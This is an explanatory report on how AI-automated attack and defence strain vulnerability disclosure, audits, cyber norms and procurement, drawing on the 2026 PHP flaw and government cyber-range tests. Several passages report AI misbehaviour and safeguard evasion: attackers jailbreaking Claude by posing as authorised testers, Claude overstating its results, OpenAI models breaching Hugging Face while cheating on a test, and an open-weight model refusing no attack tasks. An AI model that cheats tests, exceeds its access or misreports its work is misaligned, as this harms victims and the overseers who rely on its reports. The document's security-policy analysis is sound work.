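# Audit, disclosure, cyber norms and procurement when both attackers and defenders use AI

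## What does it mean for attack and defence to be partly automated?

Computer security means keeping intruders out of computers and networks, and limiting the damage when they get in. Much of it concerns vulnerabilities, or flaws, which are errors in software or hardware that let someone break its security. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to do harm or gain access. Attackers search for flaws to exploit, and defenders try to find and fix the same flaws first. Defenders also watch their systems for signs of an intrusion and respond when they see one.

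People used to do nearly all the work of attack and defence, with software as an aid, but AI systems now do part of it for both sides. An automated attacker is one whose AI tools carry out some steps of an intrusion without a person directing each one. An automated defender is a defensive system that chooses or carries out some responses without a person approving each one. Both are only partly automated. For example, a criminal may use AI to find a flaw but pick the victim himself, and a hospital may let software disconnect an office laptop but leave every decision about the intensive care network to its staff.

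Governments, software makers and large buyers have made rules for when to reveal a flaw, how to check an organisation's defences, what states may do to each other's networks and what a supplier must promise. They wrote these rules mostly with people in mind, working at human speed.

### The life of one flaw

More than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to estimates that Greig cites in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). PHP is open source, so anyone may read and reuse its code, and a small group of maintainers is responsible for the project. In October 2026 they released an emergency fix for a flaw numbered CVE-2026-109618. CVE is the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities, and also the name for a single entry in it.

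CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated such cases since 1988, divides the handling of a flaw into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The PHP flaw went through all six, though somewhat untidily.

In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, describes how one of them first noticed a flaw in 2024 while fixing a different problem that an outside audit had found. When a request used up its memory allowance, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Nobody could yet turn this into an attack. Each fix that the security team drafted had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many third-party extensions, and the team decided by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months,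 a delay the Foundation calls a structural failure.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported privately that the 2024 problem allowed remote code execution, meaning that an outsider could run commands of their choice on the server. On one common type of server, with default settings, the attacker did not need to log in. OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day. Independently finding a flaw that someone else already knows about is called rediscovery. The Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent, although Calif's audit was part of OpenAI's programme. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit the flaw.

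Calif, OpenAI and Wiz were following the usual practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which finders report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it later under agreed terms. The period of secrecy in between is called the embargo. The reason for it, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, is that public knowledge of a flaw helps attackers if the people running the software have no remedy. During the embargo, the maintainers triage reports, deciding whether each is real, how serious it is and what to do first. Then they write and test the fix. They may also give it early to distributors, the companies that package software for others, so that everyone's update is ready on the same day.

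This embargo held for ten weeks and broke two days before its planned end. On 20 October the numbers of the flaw and a closely related one began to circulate online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The Foundation alleges that early the next morning the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix, which let attackers study it while everyone else waited. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw four days before the release, so someone knew of it before the public leak.

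A fix protects a system only after someone installs it. The time between release and installation is called the patch gap, and for PHP it will be long. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which showed versions that the project no longer repairs. These figures count machines visible from the internet, not all of which are open to attack. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

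On 26 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalog, its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, and gave civilian federal agencies until that Thursday to patch. An entry in the catalog does not prove that an attack succeeded, because CISA also counts attempts, as Greig reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (2026), and the agency would not say which it had seen. Two security companies had announced successful attacks and then retracted the claim. On 27 October, Jones reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (2026) that attacks had by then succeeded. In November the maintainers had to issue another patch because their first fix was incomplete, as Arghire reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026).

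Other flaws go through the same steps with different timing. Theori used its AI testing platform to find a flaw in the Linux operating system, named it Copy Fail and reported it on 23 March 2026. The main Linux distributors released patches before Theori published a description of the flaw and a working exploit. Within five days, hundreds more versions of the exploit had appeared, most of them AI-made copies, according to CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. CISA listed the flaw within days. The harm was limited because attackers needed existing access to a machine to use Copy Fail.

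### Which steps a machine can take

Attackers and defenders do the same work when they search for software flaws. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 sites use. The search took him six hours, and he reported the flaw, which attackers do not do. In *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, Constantin (2026) reports Amazon's account of hackers whose AI agents took 11 minutes to find a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix yet exists, in the medical-imaging tool MONAI Label.

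Attackers can also start from what defenders reveal. A fix shows where the error was, so anyone who compares the old code with the new can work backwards to an exploit. Google found an AI framework built to do this, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026). Agents can sometimes find a flaw without a fix to study. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found one from a rumour of roughly what it was about. Once inside a network, an attacker can hand further steps to AI, such as looking for passwords and moving between machines.

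AI can help defenders find flaws, sort reports and draft fixes, but people still do much of the work. The PHP team uses AI to check reports and group those with a common cause, but a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). Between July and October 2026 the team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. After a flaw is found, an attacker needs one method that works on one target, while a maintainer needs a fix that breaks nothing for millions of users and then needs those users to install it.

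Most defenders work in a security operations centre, the team and tools with which an organisation watches its systems and responds to attacks. The centre collects records from across the network, and its software raises an alert when something looks wrong. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them for lack of time. This overload makes playbooks appealing. A playbook is a prepared sequence of defensive actions, such as isolating a computer and revoking its credentials, that software can start when set conditions are met.

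Playbooks are not new, and the person who writes one decides the response in advance. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) argues that the new development is a system that assesses the situation and chooses among several permitted responses on its own. The paper calls this agentic defence and regards its full form as largely conceptual or at an early stage. It notes that such systems are still tightly limited in critical infrastructure.

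### Three degrees of automation

Several authors have graded security tools by how much of the work a person still does. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the scale for self-driving cars into levels from 0 (no tools) to 5 (full autonomy). Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses five levels. He cares most about the distinction between a tool that needs approval for each action and one that acts alone within an "action envelope", a set of permitted actions that an accountable person has fixed beforehand.

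Rules also need to account for what happens if the tool is wrong. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important single test because it "converts an error into a cost". Combining approval and reversibility gives three degrees of automation. The defender's examples below follow Ghanem, except for the power grid, which comes from Yazdinejad and colleagues.

| Degree | Defender's tool | Attacker's or tester's tool | If the tool is wrong |
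|---|---|---|---|
| It advises | Flags odd behaviour in a control system for a person to interpret | Suggests where a flaw may lie and drafts an exploit | A person can still catch the error, given time and skill |
| It takes actions that can be undone | Blocks an address with automatic expiry; isolates a computer that it can restore | Runs an exploit against an isolated copy of the target | A short disruption |
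| It takes high-impact actions | Isolates a production system with no tested way back; changes the protection settings of a power grid | Exploits a live system | Harm that outlasts the error |

The degree of automation depends on the action and its setting, so it cannot be determined from the product alone. Ghanem, for example, would let a tool isolate a production computer by itself only where automatic restoration exists and has been tested, and would otherwise require a person to approve each isolation. Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on whether the organisation can tolerate the time it takes to undo. An accounts department could tolerate an hour without a connection more easily than an ambulance dispatcher could.

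A person can stay in charge of an automated action by approving it or by overriding it, which requires someone qualified to stop or reverse it in time to matter. Some decisions must be made too quickly for either. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of a power grid that may have to cut off a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. In such cases, a person has to decide earlier, by setting limits on what the tool may do. Much of the later argument about authorised defensive action concerns how to write those limits down and prove that the tool kept to them.

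The table applies differently to attackers, because a criminal has no reason to care whether the victim can undo the damage. The degrees matter for people who attack with permission, above all in a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on a system to find out whether its defences work. Ghanem would let a testing tool run exploits freely against an isolated copy of a system, but would require explicit permission for each target before the tool touched a live one.

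### Four kinds of rule

Disclosure policies determine who learns of a flaw and when. The best-known model is the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws. To put pressure on vendors, Project Zero gives them 90 days to release a fix. It then waits 30 days from the fix's release before publishing the details, to allow for the patch gap, which is the time users take to install the fix. In July 2025 the team kept both periods but began announcing each report within about a week of making it, naming the product and the deadline (Willis, 2025). AI developers now write such policies too. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the standard period for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 for reports made from January 2027.

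A customer, insurer or regulator cannot inspect an organisation's defences, so an auditor inspects them and issues a report. Most of these audits are point-in-time audits, which check controls on one date or over one past period. For example, the auditor checks whether staff who leave lose their access, whether patches are installed on schedule, and whether a penetration test took place and what resulted.

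Cyber norms are expectations of how states should behave in cyberspace, usually voluntary and not legally binding. Diplomats have negotiated them largely at the United Nations. The norms depend on attribution, because a government cannot hold anyone to them unless it can say who acted. Attribution means establishing, technically, legally or politically, who is responsible for an operation.

Procurement standards work through contracts. A buyer can require a supplier to fix flaws and report breaches within set times, and to hand over particular audit reports. A ministry or a large bank can use this to get commitments that the law doesn't require. Smaller customers often benefit too, because suppliers dislike maintaining two versions of a product.

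### What the rules take for granted

These rules differ in author and in force, but they share four assumptions.

An embargo on disclosing a flaw makes sense if independent rediscovery is rare, so that the finder and the maintainer are probably the only ones who know. Suppose the chance that an outsider finds the same flaw is 1% in any month. A three-month embargo then fails about 3% of the time, and users lose little by not being told. At 20% a month, it fails almost half the time, and the users it was meant to protect are exposed without knowing it. Both rates are invented to show how much the case for an embargo depends on the rate of rediscovery. Governments that keep flaws secret for their own intelligence work also assume that rediscovery is rare.

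Periods of 90 and 30 days make sense when a skilled person needs weeks to turn a patch into an exploit and a company needs weeks to install the patch. Some attacks were known to be faster. CISA estimated in the guidance to its 2021 directive on exploited flaws, *BOD 22-01*, that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known vulnerabilities, but had used 42% of those on the day they were disclosed. The practical conclusion was to patch the exploited vulnerabilities urgently and the rest in turn, which works as long as few are exploited.

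Yazdinejad and colleagues find that security regulation, liability rules and AI governance all assume that a person decides each consequential act. Somebody is expected to observe an incident, weigh the options and authorise a response. Auditors look for that person's signature, courts ask what he or she knew, and diplomats ask what a state intended. These inquiries are hard to apply when an automatic response crosses a border without any official having chosen it.

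A buyer who relies on a spring audit report in the winter is assuming that neither the supplier's controls nor the attackers' methods have changed much since. That was often reasonable when the controls were a firewall and a written access policy. But a defensive tool built on an AI model can behave differently after its vendor updates the model, even if the customer has changed nothing.

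## How much of attack and defence do machines do now?

Whether those assumptions still hold depends first on what AI models can do unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, measures this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The model has to find its own way to a goal, such as control of the whole network, and recover when a step fails.

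### Tests of capability

The AI Security Institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed it in 2 of 10, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. In the institute's May tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a previously unsolved range, in 3 of 10.

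Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range to date, has no weak route planted for models to find, unlike The Last Ones. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices and took five months to build. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

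Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team monitoring and responding, so the result cannot show whether a model would go unnoticed on a live network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits that the institute acknowledged. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. The institute also tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The 12 successes therefore apply to an attacker who has a model without safeguards and some internal access, and who faces no security team.

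Real products have been harder to attack. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 tasks against current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate was 63% in the easiest tier and 39% in the hard tier, but it solved nothing in the top tier, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Some solutions used previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. In a separate set of tasks on evading detection, which matters most when live defenders are present, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above its predecessor's 51%.

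A failed run may only mean that the computing budget ran out. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study from the institute, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at different computing budgets. Each doubling of the budget brought roughly the same further progress through the attack, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker with a larger budget could therefore get further than the published averages suggest.

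The best-known contest for automated defensive work is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source code for planted flaws and repaired them without human help. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. The systems found more flaws than they fixed, even though a patch only had to pass the contest's checks and did not have to satisfy the users of every program that depends on the code.

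Contests against live opponents are rarer. In March 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in a US student competition in which teams defend a network against human attackers for 16 hours. Claude came sixth of nine. Several generations of models have followed, so the result is weak evidence of current ability, but the format tests models against live opponents, which the institute's ranges do not.

### How soon anyone can run such a model

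Closed models, such as the strongest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, have private parameters, which lets their developers monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision, and the developer can never take it back. Defenders have some time to prepare between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar skill.

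In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that take a specialist ten years to learn, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The higher figure comes from the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them and because a model with the hacking skill can still stall through poor planning. The institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the real delay may be slightly shorter.

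The delay also depends on how reliable an attacker needs the model to be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British institute and its US counterpart, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It failed to turn any of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser into an exploit that could run any command, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the test in one of its ten runs. That success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try the same thing on hundreds of weakly defended companies.

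The July study left open whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Moonshot did so within months. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became public in November, with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. The two performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest. The institute judged that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

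If a delay of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, an open-weight model of similar skill would appear between March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, and the institute is unsure whether the gap will change. But the delay is short compared with the years some organisations take to replace old software.

### Attacks that have happened

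In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, including scouting networks, finding flaws and sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

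Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI. That description is more accurate for the volume of work than for the decisions, since people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The campaign was therefore partly automated, though it needed very little human labour per victim.

In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported a criminal case that needed less skill. A Russian-speaking intruder had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The intruder relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and moved on when a network was well defended. AI made the scale of the attack possible. Some intruders now use AI for harder work too, such as the hackers whose agents found a new flaw in MONAI Label.

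State use appears to have continued. Booz Allen mentions reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country. Its judgement that autonomous attack "has arrived" deserves some caution, because Booz Allen is a contractor to the US military and argues in the same document for faster development of AI for both offence and defence. However, an accident in July supports that judgement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recounts that OpenAI's models broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, using at least three previously unknown flaws.

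Nobody can work out from such cases how common AI-run attacks are. Anthropic sees misuse of its models and Amazon sees traffic that reaches its sensors, but both may miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a program typed the commands, and they have reasons to keep quiet. Security companies have reasons to publicise dramatic cases. The reports show that such attacks occur and that some succeed, but they probably over-represent attackers careless enough to use a monitored service.

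### Defence in daily use

Defenders have adopted AI most visibly for finding flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, and by late May it said the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, though fixes have come much more slowly. Software companies are also fixing more flaws in their regular updates. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449, against 309 a year earlier, according to The Next Web. Microsoft fixed 622 in the same month and credited AI for the rise. Its previous record, set in June, was 206, according to CyberScoop.

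AI can also find mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems, which software makers cannot fix for it. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several advanced models to search a staging copy of its own cloud platform for such mistakes, and it found and repaired several real ones. Its engineering and security staff took part throughout, so the exercise shows what models can add to a skilled team. A small firm with no security staff could not expect the same result.

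Evidence on alert handling is older and weaker. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono, Grana and Xu of Microsoft compared organisations before and after they adopted the company's AI assistant for security teams. Adoption was associated with a fall of about 30% in the average time to resolve an incident. The researchers warned that they could not rule out other causes, since an organisation that buys such a tool may also be improving its security in other ways. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the assistant. Analysts still made the decisions, so the study provides little evidence about automated defenders that act without approval.

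Patching remains the least automated of these jobs in practice, as the months of human discussion over the PHP fix illustrate.

### More flaws, and faster exploits

The monthly table in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* adds up to 109,348 CVEs between 1 January and 5 December 2026, compared with 47,801 in all of 2025. November 2026 alone had 17,223, almost six times as many as November 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, raised its forecast to roughly 66,000 in mid-2026, but the total had exceeded even that by early December.

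A CVE count measures published reports, and reporting habits change. In 2024, the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers and began assigning them to thousands of routine bug fixes. To reduce the effect of such changes, Epoch AI counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 major software makers and open-source projects. This group published about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the increase, but notes that more people may also have started looking.

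Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) puts the share at about 1.4%, based on a count by the security company VulnCheck. That would be about 1,500 of the flaws recorded so far this year, and defenders do not know in advance which ones. The share for recent flaws will probably rise, because attackers have had little time to use those published in the autumn. It also includes only exploitation that somebody noticed.

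VulnCheck's research in July found that 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws had been exploited, the same share as for other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that, so far, advanced models were helping defenders strengthen software more than they were helping attackers find flaws first. The figure only partly supports his conclusion, because most flaws known to have been discovered by AI come from people who reported them to the maintainer. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI keeps quiet, and if somebody later detects the attack, the CVE entry may not mention AI.

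VulnCheck also found that attackers had become faster. The average time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop. Some of this fall could be due to growth in the number of new flaws. When that number rises quickly, a larger share of the flaws available to attackers is recent, so the average age at exploitation drops even if attackers work no faster.

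The average also hides the fast cases, which matter most for disclosure rules. New versions of the Copy Fail exploit appeared within days of its publication, and somebody tried to exploit the PHP flaw before the fix came out. A monthly patching schedule is fast enough for an 80-day delay but too slow for either of these cases.

### Why the two sides gain unequally

A criminal can profit from a tool that fails nine times out of ten by using it against many companies, but a maintainer would have to withdraw a patch that broke one server in ten. Hospitals and factories have to test even a good patch before they install it, and may have to wait until they can stop the machine. AI can speed up writing and testing a fix, but services still have to keep running in the meantime.

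Many organisations are also slow to adopt new defences. Many servers still run unsupported versions of PHP, and better tools for finding flaws will not help their owners until they make this basic upgrade. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless argues in its warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the progress of AI models changes the risk for all organisations.

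One reason for long-run optimism is that a software maker, unlike an attacker, can search its code before release with full access to the source, and can protect every user with one fix. If AI makes that search cheap and thorough, few flaws should remain for attackers to find. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued that growing investment by both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later, using the search for software flaws as an example.

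A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. If the defender finds a flaw, the fix reaches a share *s* of machines and closes the flaw only on those machines. The attacker then has an average of 100 × *p* × (1 − *s* × *p*) usable flaws per machine. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Fixes reach all machines | Fixes reach 80% | Fixes reach 50% |
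|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |

When fixes reach every machine, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that they help the defender, because the number of usable flaws starts to fall. This turning point comes later as *s*, the share of machines that fixes reach, falls towards one half. If *s* is one half or less, better tools help the attacker all the way. Cisco's estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch would put PHP near the worst column.

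The long-run argument is therefore strongest for products that update themselves, such as web browsers and large cloud services, and weakest for hospital equipment, old routers and neglected websites. The calculation favours attackers in one respect, because it assumes both sides have equally good tools. Defenders with early access to closed models can search for vulnerabilities first, but this helps little unless users install the resulting fixes before open-weight models catch up.

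It understates the difficulty for defenders in two other ways. The supply of flaws is not fixed at 100, because new code keeps adding more, and many attackers don't need a software flaw, as the Fortinet intrusions showed.

The figures for 2026 fit both views. VulnCheck identified 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the number of exploited flaws was growing more slowly than the number of CVEs. The optimists' explanation would be that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did, but the slower growth could also mean that attackers already had more usable flaws than they needed. A sustained fall in successful intrusions, especially at organisations that patch promptly, would be better evidence for the optimists.

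## How long should a newly found flaw be kept secret?

For years, people who found a flaw usually kept it secret for 90 days. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic announced three days apart that they would shorten this period because other people, including attackers, now find the same flaws sooner. A shorter embargo lowers the risk that an attacker finds the flaw while it is still secret, but it also gives maintainers less time to fix it. If no fix exists when the embargo ends, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker at once.

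### The bargain behind the 90 days

Researchers who reported flaws once risked prosecution. Some published everything they found without warning, a practice known as full disclosure, and software companies slowly learned that legal threats did not protect them. Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. Valsorda (2026), who once led the security team for the programming language Go, describes its terms from the maintainer's side in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. Finders supplied insight that the maintainers lacked and kept it confidential until a fix was ready. In return, maintainers answered quickly, investigated and credited the finder.

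Without a publication deadline, a company could leave a flaw unfixed for years while its customers assumed they were safe. But the 90-day deadline is only a convention. An older version of *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting flaws, set a default of about seven days from report to publication and allowed a few weeks at most.

Project Zero's 90+30 policy, in force from 2021, allowed 30 days for the patch gap, but many fixes pass through several companies before they reach users. Willis called the resulting delay the "upstream patch gap". For example, a chip maker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use the chip have not yet included the repair in their own updates.

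### The new policies

Project Zero will now publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix. The period is 90 days for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). Project Zero has also dropped the extra 30 days it allowed for users to install a fix. Silvanovich argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so waiting another month only gives users a false sense of secrecy. The change is also practical, because the team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

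For now, the new policy delays publication for flaws fixed early and speeds it up for those fixed close to the deadline. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 20, Project Zero used to publish the details on day 50. It now waits until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. For a flaw fixed on day 85, publication moves from day 115 to day 90. Vendors that missed the 90-day deadline already faced publication, so most of the tightening will come in 2027 and 2028.

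Anthropic is moving faster. Its 30-day period for flaws of high or critical severity starts in January 2027, and its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period for all other flaws to 45 days. If a maintainer does not reply, the company will aim to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30.

Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Project Zero has abolished its own waiting period, although both expect attackers to use the same kind of AI. The wait does little against attackers who can work out the flaw from a patch, but it may slow down those who would only copy a published exploit. The hundreds of copies of the Copy Fail exploit suggest that such attackers are common.

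Anthropic has not always enforced its deadline. When it announced the change, it still had not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Extensions help struggling maintainers, but a vendor that expects one has less reason to hurry.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no deadline. The company usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer, but it may publish without consent if, for instance, attackers are using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it chose not to set a deadline because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix. Project Zero and Anthropic have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same trend.

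| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from report to publication | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | No fixed period |
| Effect of severity | None | Sets the period; Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating | No fixed effect |
| Extra time | Rare exceptions, for example for hardware | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress; more in exceptional cases | By agreement |
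| Wait after a fix | No separate period | About 30 days before full technical details | No fixed period |
| Flaws already under attack | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | OpenAI may publish without consent |
| Findings that no person has reviewed | No separate rule; the policy assumes high-quality reports | The new deadlines do not apply | An engineer reviews each finding before OpenAI reports it |

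Silvanovich ignores severity because it affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic allows a longer period for lesser flaws, which gives maintainers time to fix the dangerous ones first. By contrast, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, lets reporters post anything below high severity publicly right away, which saves maintainers the effort of keeping minor flaws secret.

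Anthropic's exemption for unreviewed findings fits badly with its argument about rediscovery. The exemption covers findings from OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects with Anthropic's models and sends the results directly to maintainers. A flaw that a model found without human help is, if anything, more likely to be found by another model. But nobody has yet confirmed that these findings are real, and a deadline would make maintainers investigate false alarms under time pressure.

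### How likely is it that somebody else finds the flaw?

If rediscovery happens at a constant rate *r* per day, the chance that the flaw is rediscovered within *T* days is 1 − e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often others find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart for the think tank RAND, used 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 that a private research group had developed. The researchers checked how many of the underlying flaws had later become public, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. CyberScoop reported the result: others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws after a year and about 40% after 14 years. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, arrived at 15 to 20% within a year, using data that included flaws in Android and the Chrome browser.

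Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. RAND's method could miss a second owner who also kept the flaw secret. Many researchers study Android and Chrome and report what they find, so duplicate discoveries become known.

The table shows the formula's results for these estimates and for an assumed case in which somebody else finds half of all flaws within 60 days.

| Rate of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
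|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year (RAND) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 15% a year (Herr and colleagues, low) | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 20% a year (Herr and colleagues, high) | 0.4% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Median of 60 days (assumed) | 8% | 29% | 50% | 65% |

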